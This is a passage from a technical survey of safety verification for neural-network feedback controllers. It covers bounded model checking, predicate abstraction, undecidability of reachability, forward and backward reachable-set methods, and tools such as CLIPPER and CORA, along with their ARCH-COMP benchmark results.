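| Off | Off | x₀ | The target needs x₀ ≤ −1, but x₀ ≥ −0.5 |
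| On | Off | −x₀ | The target needs x₀ ≥ 1, but x₀ ≤ 0.5 |
| Off | On | −x₀ | x₀ ≤ 0 and x₁ = x₀ ≥ 0 leave only x₀ = 0, which stays at 0 |
| On | On | x₀ | x₀ ≥ 0 and x₁ = −x₀ ≥ 0 leave only x₀ = 0, which stays at 0 |

In the top two rows, the loop can follow the pattern but doesn't arrive in the target. In the bottom two, only a state of exactly zero fits the pattern. Both branches of the ReLU give the same output at zero, so counting zero as off doesn't change the network's output. "On" then requires a positive input, and no state fits the bottom two rows.

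Those two conflicts arise because the next state is −|x|, so the state is never positive after step one. This reasoning doesn't depend on the initial set or the target, and it applies equally at steps 4 and 5 or at steps 8 and 9. A verifier could therefore store "off, then on" and "on, then on" as conflicts and reject every pattern that contains either.

For T = 10 there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. Stored conflicts eliminate the 1,022 in which the neuron is on at step 1 or later. In the remaining two, the neuron is either off throughout or on only at step 0. The final state is x₀ in one case and −x₀ in the other. Neither can be as low as −1, so two linear programs complete the proof.

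The saving depends on the dynamics. With a disturbance of up to 0.2, the loop can follow all 1,024 patterns. If the state is 0.1 or −0.1, a disturbance of 0.2 makes the next state 0.1, and a disturbance of 0 makes it −0.1. The disturbance can therefore turn the neuron on or off at each step, so a verifier can discard a pattern only by showing that it misses the target. To look for neurons that cannot switch in larger networks, verifiers usually compute bounds on the neurons' inputs, which is part of forward set propagation.

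### Searching with sets of states

Symbolic model checking groups runs by the states they occupy, so paths that lead to the same states need only one calculation. Dong and colleagues define a forward and a backward version. In the forward version, F₀ is the initial set, and each Fᵢ₊₁ contains the successors of the states in Fᵢ. In the backward version, B₀ is the set of states that violate the safety property, and each Bᵢ₊₁ contains the predecessors of the states in Bᵢ. The system is unsafe if some Fᵢ overlaps the violating states or, equivalently, if some Bᵢ overlaps the initial set. If either search has found no overlap and its latest set contains no new states, it can stop, and the system is proved safe.

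Both searches stop quickly on the undisturbed hand-solved loop. The forward search starts with F₀ = [−0.5, 0.5] and then computes F₁ = [−0.5, 0], which F₀ already contains. The backward search starts with B₀ = [−2, −1], whose backprojection set is B₁ = [−2, −1] ∪ [1, 2]. B₂ is the same as B₁. No forward set intersects the target and no backward set intersects the initial set, so each search proves safety for every horizon.

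A digital circuit has finitely many states, so its forward sets eventually contain no new ones. A loop with real-valued states may keep reaching new states forever. If x' = x/2 and the system starts in [1, 2], the forward sets are [0.5, 1], [0.25, 0.5] and so on, with new states at every step. A bounded check stops at step T.

Conflicts are useful for this kind of search too. Dong and colleagues study complementary approximate reachability, a method that keeps outer approximations of the states that can reach a violation. When the solver proves that a state cannot step into one of these sets, it returns an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the facts about the state that is enough for the proof. The method then removes every state that shares those facts. A single proof may have several cores, and the order in which the solver considers the facts affects which one it returns. When Dong and colleagues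 put facts from the previous core first, the average time to prove that a state could not reach one of the sets fell from 0.95 to 0.63 seconds.

### Early results with neural controllers

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, applied forward search with exact sets to neural controllers. They divided the network's two-dimensional input region into polygons on which the network is affine (linear plus a constant). Within each polygon, the next state is an affine function of the current one, so the successors of a polygon form another polygon. They considered only the sign patterns that inputs in the region could produce, whereas earlier work had enumerated all 2ⁿ patterns at each layer.

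They tested three controllers from earlier work, for a pendulum, a quadcopter and a satellite. All three models had two state variables and affine transition functions. For comparison they ran ReluPlex, a solver for networks with ReLUs, with a limit of one hour per model:

| Model | Steps with exact polygons | Steps with ReluPlex |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51, where it found a failure | 2 |
| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
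| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

Sotoudeh and Thakur attribute most of the difference to reuse. Their method computes the reachable states after one step and continues from there, whereas the ReluPlex check starts over for each longer horizon. The pendulum failure took about 30 minutes to find. The failure also shows how much a verdict can depend on T, since this controller would have passed a sound check with a horizon of 50 steps.

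These step counts are from 2019, and results from exact polygons in two dimensions are weak evidence about policies with many state variables. In the same year, Akintunde and colleagues applied bounded checking to recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. They unrolled each network into one without a memory and encoded the result as a mixed-integer program, according to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023). Supplying each input at the step that used it worked better than supplying them all at the start, because it required fewer variables and constraints. The method still had difficulty scaling in the experiments.

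### Checking one decision at a time

Policy predicate abstraction avoids the repeated copies of the network. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced it for planning problems in which the state consists of bounded integers and the policy chooses from a list of actions. An action may have several possible outcomes.

The method groups states by a list of yes-or-no conditions called predicates, such as x = 7 or x ≤ y. All states that give the same answers form one abstract state. One abstract state has a transition to another if the policy's action can take at least one real state in the first to a real state in the second. The verifier searches forward from the abstract states that contain starting states. If it never reaches an abstract state that contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for any number of steps.

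Suppose there are two integer variables, x and y, a single predicate x ≥ y, and an action that lowers x by 1. The action can change the predicate from true to false only if x = y beforehand. This transition exists if we ignore the policy, because the action leads from x = y = 1 to x = 0 and y = 1. But if the policy never selects the action when x = y, the transition disappears. Checking this involves only one decision, so the query contains one copy of the network, while a bounded check over n steps needs n copies in the same formula.

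There may be many of these queries, and each can take a long time to solve. Vinzent and colleagues therefore try faster tests first. One leaves out the network and checks whether any state allows the transition. Another leaves out the effects of the action and checks whether the policy selects that action in any state in the group. They also let the state variables take fractional values so they can use Marabou, a solver specialised for ReLU networks. If there is no solution even with fractions, the transition doesn't exist. If the solver returns a fractional value such as x = 3.5, the verifier can split the problem into x ≤ 3 and x ≥ 4 and run the solver on each part.

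They tested the method on a racing game and on versions of three other planning problems: stacking blocks, sliding tiles and transporting goods. The method was practical only with the faster tests. With them, it could outperform both a bounded check and a search that listed every state the policy can reach. But these results depended on predicates that the researchers chose by hand. An intermediate number of predicates worked best, because too few made the groups large and the network queries slow, while too many made the number of abstract states grow sharply.

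This method can also give a "safe" verdict to a policy that gets stuck. If the network selects an action that the current state does not permit, the run ends there and cannot go on to reach an unsafe state. Vinzent and colleagues leave checking for such deadlocks to future work.

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated the choice of predicates in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023). Their verifier starts with no predicates and adds some whenever it finds that no real run can follow an abstract path to an unsafe state. Such paths arise because the transitions into and out of a group may rely on different states in that group. Sometimes no sequence of real actions matches the path, and sometimes the actions are possible but the policy would have selected a different one at some point.

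Suppose the path requires the policy to select a certain action, but the run has reached x = 3, where the policy selects a different one. If the verifier has found that the policy would select the required action at x = 4, as it has here, it can add the predicate x < 4 to put the two states in different groups. It can instead add predicates that separate x = 3 from every other state.

To decide whether an abstract path is real, the verifier finds one sequence of states that fits the actions, then runs the policy on each state. This check can miss a real failure that starts from a different state, but an exact check would again need one copy of the network per step. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the method is still complete, because later refinements make up for what a single check misses. They also compared it with nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, by translating the network into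 nuXmv's input language. NuXmv was sometimes better at finding unsafe paths, but only the abstraction method proved any policies safe. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann have since extended the approach to systems whose actions have probabilistic outcomes (*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*).

### Why the horizon cannot simply be dropped

Predicate abstraction can answer questions without a horizon because its planning problems have finitely many states. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann prove that reachability is undecidable for neural feedback loops with real-valued states, so no algorithm can determine for every such loop whether some run ever reaches the target. The problem remains undecidable even if the plant simply takes the network's output as its next state.

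The proof makes a network imitate a two-counter machine, a very simple kind of computer. Its memory consists of two whole numbers, called counters, and its program is a numbered list of instructions. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter unless it is already zero, or jump to another instruction if a counter is zero. The last instruction is STOP. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it eventually stops.

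The state of the loop holds three numbers: the current line p and the two counters. One pass through the network has to carry out one instruction. For each line ℓ, a few ReLUs form a switch that equals 1 when p = ℓ and 0 for every other whole number, for example

a = ReLU(ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − ℓ))

If line ℓ adds 1 to a counter c, the new counter is c + a and the new line is p + a. If it subtracts 1, the new counter is ReLU(c − a), which cannot fall below zero. For a jump to line m when c = 0, the quantity z = ReLU(a − c) equals 1 only if line ℓ is active and the counter is zero. The new line is then

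p + a + (m − ℓ − 1)·z

which equals m if the jump takes place and ℓ + 1 if it doesn't. Since only one switch is on at a time, the network can contain the parts for all the instructions, and only the active one changes anything.

The initial set is the single state (0, 0, 0), and the target set contains all states in which p is the number of the STOP line. The loop reaches the target exactly when the machine stops, so an algorithm that could answer every reachability question could also decide whether any given two-counter machine stops. Schilling and Zimmermann's network needs only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. One hidden layer is enough if it is wide and the state has more variables.

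Therefore, no general formula can supply a sufficient horizon. If we could always compute a T such that a target not reached by step T is never reached, a bounded check up to T would answer the unbounded question. Individual loops can still have proofs that hold for all time, as the loop solved by hand does.

Without repetition, the problem is hard but decidable. Schilling and Zimmermann cite earlier work showing that it is NP-complete to decide whether a single pass through a ReLU network can lead from one polyhedron to another, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

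For some plants, the unbounded question is semi-decidable, which means a procedure will eventually find a run to the target if one exists, but may never stop if none does. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for plants whose behaviour a Büchi automaton can recognise. Such an automaton is a finite-state machine that reads infinite strings, in this case the binary digits of the numbers involved. These plants include multi-mode linear maps, in which each mode has its own linear update rule and linear inequalities determine the next mode. Such maps can describe the dynamics of adaptive cruise control. The procedure runs bounded checks with horizons of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops at the first one that finds a run to the target.

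## Searching forward and the error that accumulates

Forward search starts from the initial set and computes, one step at a time, where the system can go. The exact forward reachable sets R(t) can break into more pieces at each step, because the bend in each ReLU can cut a piece in two. Most tools therefore replace each R(t) with a simpler set that contains it, often a box, which has one interval for each state variable. The box usually includes some states the system can't reach. The next step computes successors for those states too, so an early error carries over into later sets.

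### One step of the hand-solved loop

The hand-solved loop, x' = x − 2·ReLU(x), starts in [−0.5, 0.5]. Plain interval arithmetic works out the range of each term separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 0.5, so 2·ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and

x' ∈ [−0.5 − 1, 0.5 − 0] = [−1.5, 0.5]

This interval overlaps the unsafe set [−2, −1], but this is a false alarm because the true set is [−0.5, 0]. The lower end combines the smallest state, −0.5, with the largest ReLU output, 0.5, even though that output occurs only when x is 0.5. Repeating the calculation gives [−2.5, 0.5] and then [−3.5, 0.5]. The lower end falls by 1 at every step, while the true set stays the same.

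According to Everett and colleagues, some earlier methods did roughly this with whole policies, by bounding the possible control inputs and then applying the extreme ones from every state. Everett and colleagues instead keep linear bounds that tie the control input to the state, as the triangle relaxation does. As in the bounded model check, the triangle's slanted upper edge over [−0.5, 0.5] keeps x' at or above −0.5. The other two edges, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, give x' ≤ x and x' ≤ −x, so x' can't be positive. The resulting interval, [−0.5, 0], is exactly the true set and proves that the step is safe.

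A faster verifier uses a single lower line, y ≥ αx, which gives x' ≤ (1 − 2α)x. The upper bound on x' is 0.5 with α = 0 or α = 1, but it is 0 with α = 0.5, so tuning the slope recovers the exact answer.

Splitting the initial set also helps. If the verifier cuts it at 0 and 0.25, plain interval arithmetic gives [−0.5, 0], [−0.5, 0.25] and [−0.75, 0] for the three pieces, and none of them touches the unsafe set. Everett and colleagues combined linear bounds with splitting. In their 2021 experiments this reduced the excess size of the sets by a factor of five and took 150 times less computation than the best earlier method.

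### Boxes that grow when the system turns

Boxes can add error even without a neural network. Suppose a system has two state variables and each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin. The initial set is an upright square centred on the origin. After one step the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. Rotating that box and enclosing it again gives a box twice as wide as the original. After eight steps every state is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the original. This growth is called wrapping error.

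Concrete propagation computes a new box at every step. Li and colleagues describe how to do this with a general-purpose network verifier, which computes a certified box for one step and then repeats the calculation from that box. Each new box discards the relations between state variables and between steps.

Symbolic propagation keeps those relations by bounding the state at step t with linear functions of the starting state and the disturbances. It computes numeric bounds only at the end. In the rotating system, eight 45-degree turns make a full rotation, so symbolic propagation returns the original square.

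Symbolic propagation takes more computation because it traces each bound back through all the earlier steps. It also depends on concrete propagation, because a relaxation is valid only over a stated range. For example, the tool needs a range for the state at step 7 before it can construct the triangle relaxations for the neurons at that step. A concrete pass supplies these ranges, and if its boxes are very wide, the symbolic bounds will be loose as well.

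### Propagating sets or solving one problem

Akinwande and colleagues divide the existing tools into two families. One family, the propagative tools, passes a set from one step to the next. CORA, a propagative tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, which are sets described by polynomials in a few bounded parameters. These sets can tilt and curve, so they follow a turning system much more closely than boxes do.

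Combinatorial tools encode the plant and the policy together as a mixed-integer program, much like the unrolled constraints of the previous section. OvertPoly encloses each nonlinear term of the plant between two surfaces made of flat pieces over a grid. Integer variables select the piece and switch each ReLU on or off. This joint encoding makes the bounds tight, but the number of either-or choices grows with the network, the grid and the horizon.

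Akinwande and colleagues say that combinatorial tools are precise but don't scale to large networks, while propagative tools scale better but lose too much precision. Their measurements only partly support this, since CORA, a propagative tool, produced the smallest final set on more test problems than any other tool.

### How CLIPPER works

*Closing the Loop*, which Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, introduced CLIPPER, a tool designed to analyze the whole loop without a mixed-integer solver. CLIPPER unrolls the loop into one graph whose inputs are the starting state and the disturbances, then puts linear bounds on every nonlinear operation. For the plant, it starts from the same kind of grid as OvertPoly but replaces the many flat pieces with one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound.

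These bounds are looser, so CLIPPER tightens them by splitting the range into pieces. For example, the line 2x is a valid upper bound on the term x² for x between 0 and 2, but at x = 1 it gives 2, while the true value is 1. If CLIPPER splits the range at 1, it can use the line x on the left and 3x − 2 on the right, and both match the true value at the split.

CLIPPER searches by branch-and-bound. Its list of subproblems starts with only one, covering all starts and all disturbances. CLIPPER takes a subproblem from the list and does the following:

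1. It computes linear bounds on the quantity in the property. If they prove the property, the subproblem is finished.
2. If they don't, it looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, the search stops and returns it.
3. Otherwise it splits the subproblem in two and adds both parts to the list.

When the list is empty, CLIPPER reports that the property holds. This is sound because every run in a subproblem belongs to at least one of its two parts.

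A split can fix a neuron as on or off, or it can divide the range of a state variable at any step, for example into runs whose position at step 12 is below 3 and runs where it is above 3. Verifiers for a single network pass have no equivalent of this second kind of split. CLIPPER estimates how strongly the final bound depends on each candidate and picks the one with the highest estimate. After splitting a state variable's range at an intermediate step, it reruns concrete propagation from each half so that the later relaxations fit the smaller ranges.

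Akinwande and colleagues compared splitting only the starting states with splitting intermediate states as well, allowing 96 pieces in both cases. Splitting both made the final set 1.4 times smaller for a model car and 1.7 times smaller for a rotating rigid body, but took 25 and 15 per cent longer, respectively.

CLIPPER never split a neuron in the reported tests. The policy for the model car has 500 neurons, but only seven were unstable in the first concrete pass, and most of the error came from the plant. The tests therefore provide little evidence about policies whose neurons are the main source of error.

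### Results on the competition benchmarks

ARCH-COMP is a yearly "friendly competition" for verification tools, with a category for neural network controllers. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problem instances from the 2025 edition, built on nine systems. They simulated each instance and concluded that four of the 12 specifications don't hold. For those four, they measured how quickly each tool could compute the reachable sets and counted the instance as solved if the tool succeeded.

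By this count CLIPPER solved 10 instances and CORA, the next best, solved eight. The gap is smaller for proofs, as CLIPPER certified six of the eight specifications that hold and CORA certified five. The table shows the time in seconds for those eight specifications.

| Instance | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.5 | 12.0 | 60.4 |
| Cart on a spring (TORA 1) | 0.7 | 562.0 | 2.0 |
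| Model car (Unicycle) | 79.1 | 3,941.0 | 13.3 |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | Unsupported | Inconclusive |
| Robot navigation 1 | 865.1 | Unsupported | 265.1 |
| Robot navigation 2 | 105.5 | Unsupported | 7.4 |
| Quadrotor | Inconclusive | Unsupported | Inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | Inconclusive | Unsupported | Inconclusive |

OvertPoly could handle only four of the 12 instances, mainly because its encoding needs ReLU policies and many of the other instances use smooth activation functions. CLIPPER was much faster on all four. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the model car and on both navigation problems, where the vehicle turns. CLIPPER reports every set as an upright box, and Akinwande and colleagues think wrapping error is the likely reason it was slower on those problems.

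None of the six tools in the comparison solved the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, or the docking problem, which has four.

A separate test used an emergency-braking system that reads camera images, which a neural network generates. Earlier researchers had divided the system's states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, in part by a braking-distance argument that requires no analysis of the network. The other 2,752 remain undecided.

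*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, July 2026) gives the next edition's results. CLIPPER did not take part, but four other tools ran the same benchmarks as in 2025, now with continuous-time plants. CORA and CROWN-Reach, which joins a neural network verifier to a continuous-time plant analyser, each proved 10 of CLIPPER's 12 instances and disproved an eleventh, the airplane. CROWN-Reach had certified only one of the eight true specifications in Akinwande and colleagues' comparison, but they had to modify its code to work in discrete time, so their result is weak evidence about the unmodified tool.

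The quadrotor is among the instances that both CORA and CROWN-Reach proved. CORA needed 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. A third tool, JuliaReach, succeeded only with an initial set a hundred times narrower in each of the six variables that vary. Docking remained unsolved for the full range of initial speeds, but JuliaReach proved it for half that range.

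How engineers train a policy can affect verification as much as the choice of tool. The two navigation instances differ only in the policy, and the second policy was trained to be robust to uncertainty about the state. CORA verified the standard policy in 412 seconds and the robust one in 2.3 seconds. JuliaReach could verify only the robust one.

### From time steps to continuous time

The competition's plants follow differential equations. Akinwande and colleagues convert these to a discrete-time system with Euler's method, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step. A proof about the resulting system doesn't cover what happens between steps. The path it covers also differs slightly from the plant's real path, because the real rate of change varies during each step.

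This difference reversed the result on TORA 2 and TORA 3, in which a cart on a frictionless spring carries a rotating weight that can push it only weakly. At some moment within five seconds, the cart must have both a position in [−0.1, 0.2] and a velocity in [−0.9, −0.6]. Akinwande and colleagues mark both specifications as false, but all four tools in the 2026 competition proved them true in continuous time.

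No policy could reach the goal in the Euler version, however well it controlled the real cart. If position and velocity are the coordinates of a point, a spring that nothing pushes keeps that point at a constant distance from the origin in continuous time. An Euler step of length δ multiplies the distance by √(1 + δ²), which is 1.118 for the half-second steps that Akinwande and colleagues list. The weight can reduce the distance by at most 0.05 per step. The distance is at least 0.86 at the start and at least 0.97 from step 2 onward, while every point in the goal is within 0.93 of the origin. At steps 0 and 1, the cart is still far to the left of the goal.

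The same arithmetic casts doubt on one of CLIPPER's six certificates. TORA 1 requires the cart to stay between −2 and 2, and the paper lists one-second steps. With steps that long, the cart in the Euler version is beyond −2.3 at step 3 from every permitted start, whatever the policy does. CLIPPER and four other tools report that the specification holds, so the listed parameters and the reported result can't both be right. The most likely explanation is that the tools analysed shorter steps than the paper lists.

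Whether the same network passes verification can also depend on how time is modeled. In the single pendulum benchmark, the angle must be between 0 and 1 radian from half a second until one second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for a policy that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. But immrax, which models the policy as acting continuously, found a starting state from which the pendulum reaches that range too late. Akinwande and colleagues' Euler version also fails.

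Shorter steps would bring the Euler version closer to the real plant, but the verifier needs more of them to cover the same period, and each step adds error. In the competition's cart-pole benchmark, the policy acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 steps. CORA could verify this benchmark only after shrinking the initial set to 40 per cent of its width in every dimension. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) cites earlier work in which raising the control frequency reduced the area that could be proved safe, even though faster control usually performs better.

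ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoid the repeated steps by analysing a policy that acts continuously. Their method divides the state space into cells and fits a linear model to the policy's output in each one. It then adds enough uncertainty to cover the largest difference between the model and the network, and existing network verifiers can check that the added uncertainty is sufficient. A standard continuous-time tool can analyse the resulting system. The state may leave the region where the linear model is valid, so the method tests for this and enlarges the region if necessary. When they applied the method to an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway, they found that some of the required checks were too hard for current network verifiers.

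### Where the target set comes in

The forward recursion doesn't use the target set, so a tool can compute every set up to the horizon before anyone specifies what is unsafe, then compare those sets with any number of targets. For the hand-solved loop, the sets that rule out [−2, −1] also rule out [0.6, 1] with no further propagation.

The drawback is that the tool may do a lot of computation to tighten sets that are nowhere near the target, so some methods use the target to choose which sets to tighten. *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (2024) presents one called CARV. It uses concrete propagation, which takes little computation, until a set conflicts with the safety constraint. It then recomputes that set symbolically from a recent step, going further back only if the conflict remains, up to a fixed limit. If the conflict remains at the limit,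 CARV returns "false", which here means inconclusive.

In the rotating system, suppose the initial square extends from −1 to 1 in both variables and a state is unsafe if its first variable is 3 or more. The concrete boxes at steps 1 to 4 extend to 1.41, 2, 2.83 and 4, so the first conflict comes at step 4. A symbolic calculation over the last two steps rotates the step 2 box by 90 degrees, which leaves it unchanged. The new box at step 4 therefore extends only to 2 and doesn't reach the unsafe region. If the unsafe region had started at 5, the looser concrete box would have been sufficient. CLIPPER likewise uses concrete propagation by default and applies symbolic bounds to the steps where the check fails.

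The target also determines how much precision a proof needs. In the model car benchmark, simulated runs enter the goal only at the last moment. JuliaReach had to divide the initial set into 21 boxes and compute the reachable set at exactly 10 seconds, because the set for the final time interval would have been too large to fit inside the goal.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking problem to its target, since the speed limit depends on the distance between the two spacecraft and the unsafe set has a curved boundary. That may be only part of the explanation, because CORA's reachable sets for docking grew out of control while its simulated runs stayed stable. This growth would have made a proof difficult even for a target with flat sides.

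## Searching backward through a network that has no inverse

Forward search has to follow runs from every initial state, including those that never come near the target. Backward search avoids this, and it works best when runs from the initial set spread widely but few states lead to the target.

### A robot that can pass on either side

Rober and colleagues built an example of this kind. A robot moves in a plane, and a small ReLU policy sets its horizontal and vertical velocity once a second. The obstacle is a square two units wide, centred on the origin. The robot starts in a one-unit square centred five units to the left of the origin. The policy steers it above the obstacle from some starting points and below from others.

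None of the simulated runs hits the obstacle, but a forward tool that uses a single box at each step can't prove that every run avoids it. The box has to contain both groups of runs and therefore the space between them, where the obstacle is. Cutting the initial square in two would help only if the cut exactly followed the line where the learned policy changes direction, because any piece that straddles the line has the same problem.

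The backward sets stay small because the policy steers away from the obstacle. Rober and colleagues' outer approximations of these sets remained close to the obstacle and never touched the initial square, which proves that the robot avoids the obstacle for all nine steps analyzed. The backward analysis took 2.35 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for the inconclusive forward analysis.

They also tested a policy deliberately trained to drive towards the obstacle from states along one diagonal. The fifth and sixth backward sets overlapped the initial set, so the tool did not certify the policy as safe. The overlap alone would have been inconclusive, but simulated runs did reach the obstacle after six seconds.

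A backward search can stop early if no state leads to the target, because the first backward set is then empty, whereas a forward search has to continue to the horizon. The backward sets also don't depend on the initial set, so engineers can reuse them to check any number of possible initial sets.

### Why the network cannot run in reverse

For many systems without a neural network, switching from forward to backward analysis takes only a change of variables. A network is harder to reverse because different inputs can produce the same output. If a ReLU outputs 0, its input could have been zero or any negative number, so working backward through even one neuron can give an unbounded set.

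The weights cause a similar problem. Suppose a layer computes only the sum of two state variables. A sum of 3 could come from (1, 2), (0, 3) or (−100, 103), so the preimage of 3, the set of inputs that produce it, is a line. The layer's weight matrix has no inverse, which is common in control because a policy often has more state variables than outputs.

The plant can make the set bounded again, since the next state usually depends on the current state as well as the control input. In the hand-solved loop, every state at or below zero produces a control input of 0, but only those in [−2, −1] stay in the target. The set may still have separate pieces, as it does here, because the states in [1, 2] also lead to the target. A larger network can produce many more pieces.

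Researchers have designed invertible networks, but a verifier that required them would not work on most existing policies. Bak and Tran's backward analysis of ACAS Xu avoided inversion by rounding the network's inputs to a grid, which changes the controller.

### Bounding the policy over a region

Rober and colleagues search backward without inverting the network. Forward tools can compute linear bounds on a policy over a given region of inputs, and the backreachable set can serve as that region because it contains every state from which the policy could reach the target.

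The method applies to linear plants, x' = Ax + Bv + c, where A and B are known matrices, c is a known vector and v is the control input. For a target set X and permitted inputs U, one step back takes three calculations:

1. Find the smallest and largest value of each state variable for which some v satisfies Ax + Bv + c ∈ X and v ∈ U. These values define a box R that contains the backreachable set.
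2. Use a network verifier to find linear functions L and H such that L(x) ≤ u(x) ≤ H(x) for every x in R.
3. Find the smallest and largest value of each state variable again, now with the constraints Ax + Bv + c ∈ X, L(x) ≤ v ≤ H(x) and x ∈ R.

When X and U are polyhedra, all these constraints are linear, so we can find each smallest or largest value with one linear program. The final box is a sound outer approximation of the backprojection set. If the policy takes a state x into X, then x satisfies the constraints of step 1 with v = u(x), so x is in R. The same v satisfies the constraints of step 3, so x is in the final box.

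In the hand-solved loop, with control inputs from −8 to 0 and the target [−2, −1], step 1 gives R = [−2, 4]. For step 2, the triangle relaxation requires the neuron's output y to be at least 0 and at least x. The next state, x − 2y, must be at least −2, so y can be at most (x + 2)/2. Combining this limit with y ≥ 0 gives x ≥ −2, and combining it with y ≥ x gives x ≤ 2, so step 2 gives [−2, 2]. The policy's bounds remove the states between 2 and 4, which some other controller could bring into the target.

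### Several steps back

To go back further, a tool can treat the latest box as the new target and repeat the three calculations. The error then grows with each step, as it does in concrete forward propagation. The alternative is again a symbolic calculation, which puts the constraints for all steps up to the target into one linear program. A state three steps from the target must then pass through the two-step and one-step boxes, with a control input between the linear bounds at each step.

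In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) compared three versions on a double integrator, a system whose state is a position and a velocity and whose control input is an acceleration. The error in the table is the excess area of the last box divided by the area of the smallest box around the true set. They estimated the true set by simulation.

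| Version | How it handles several steps | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | One step at a time | 24.5 | 0.86 s |
| HyBReach-LP | All steps in each linear program | 4.68 | 0.84 s |
| ReBReach-LP | One step at a time, then a second pass with all steps | 2.97 | 1.43 s |

An error of 24.5 means the box is 25.5 times as large as it needs to be. Rober and colleagues recommend HyBReach-LP, which removes most of the error and takes no longer than BReach-LP.

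Part of the remaining error comes from bounding the policy over all of R at once. Splitting R into cells and bounding the policy separately in each gives tighter bounds, but a uniform grid spends computation on cells that can't affect the result. Rober and colleagues therefore use samples to decide where to split. They simulate random states from R and draw a box around those that reach the target. The outer approximation has to cover that box however tight the bounds are, so there is no reason to split inside it. The algorithm splits the cell farthest from the box and stops splitting a cell once its constraints have no solution.

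### Six state variables

Guided splitting made the largest difference on a quadrotor model with six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. The quadrotor's control policy had two hidden layers of 20 neurons. With a uniform grid, the proof needed five divisions along each variable, or 15,625 cells. The table shows how the computation time fell as Rober and colleagues added improvements.

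| Configuration | Time |
|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 3,796 s |
| Faster handling of many similar linear programs | 2,064 s |
| Also skipping linear programs that can't enlarge the box | 1,365 s |
| Also replacing the grid with guided splitting, up to 750 cells | 28 s |

The backward search was planned for six steps but could stop after one, because the first outer set lay entirely inside the target set. No state outside the target can therefore enter it in one step, so a run that starts outside stays outside, and the proof covers every horizon.

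However, this target set leaves out some collisions because it contains only states in which each velocity component is between −1 and 1. A faster quadrotor could be at the obstacle's position without being in the target set, so the proof doesn't rule out such a collision.

These results date from 2022, and the quadrotor model was linear. The 12-variable quadrotor in the verification competition is a much harder problem.

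### Nonlinear plants and a flaw behind the obstacle

If the plant is nonlinear, its equations cannot be constraints in a linear program. Rober and colleagues use a mixed-integer program with piecewise-linear bounds on each nonlinear term, much as OvertPoly does in forward analysis. They first bound the terms over the whole operating domain and solve for a box around the backreachable set, then recompute the bounds over that smaller box, where they are tighter. The program encodes the ReLU policy exactly, so the remaining error comes from the plant's bounds and from reporting each set as a box.

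They tested this version on a robot whose policy outputs a speed and a heading. The backward sets did not intersect the initial set for nine steps, so the robot was safe over that horizon. But the sets formed a chain extending to the right of the obstacle, although the policy was supposed to steer the robot away from it.

The cause was that the training data represented headings as angles from 0 to 2π, and both ends of this range mean "right". Just above the horizontal axis, the headings in the data were near 0, and just below it they were near 2π. A ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere in between it has to output π, which means "left". A robot to the right of the obstacle then drives back into it.

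No state in the initial set leads to this failure within nine steps, so a forward search from that set would not have found it. Rober and colleagues point out that with headings from −π to π, the dangerous states would have been to the left of the obstacle, and the backward sets would have reached the initial set. The ACAS Xu advisory that switched sides as an angle wrapped around may have had a similar cause.

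### Splitting the target as well

Splitting R can reduce the error only to a certain level. Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, attribute this limit to the multi-step calculations. When the tool computes the set two steps from the target, it can split that set's region into small cells and bound the policy tightly in each. But a run from any of these cells may pass through any part of the one-step box, so for the second step the tool has to use bounds that hold over that whole box, and adding cells at the two-step stage doesn't tighten them.

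The error still levelled off when tilted boxes replaced upright ones. Splitting the target set too solved this problem. The tool follows each piece of the target backward separately and combines the results at the end. Fewer states lead to a small piece than to the whole target, so the boxes are smaller and the policy bounds stay tight at every step.

With n state variables, T steps, q target pieces and s cells for each piece at each step, the method solves 2·n·s·q·T linear programs. The same number of programs can therefore be divided differently between target pieces and cells. Over five steps of the double integrator, one target piece with 144 cells left an error that more cells couldn't reduce. Sixteen pieces with nine cells each required the same number of programs and brought the error close to zero. Splitting only the target did worst, because the region for each piece was still large.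 Overall, combining the two kinds of splitting reduced the error by nearly a factor of ten for the same computation time.

### DRIP: using each answer to improve the next

The backreachable set is often much larger than the backprojection set, so the tool has to bound the policy over many irrelevant states. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) shrinks this region repeatedly. After computing an outer set, it bounds the closed loop again over that set alone. The smaller region gives tighter bounds, which give a smaller outer set for the next round.

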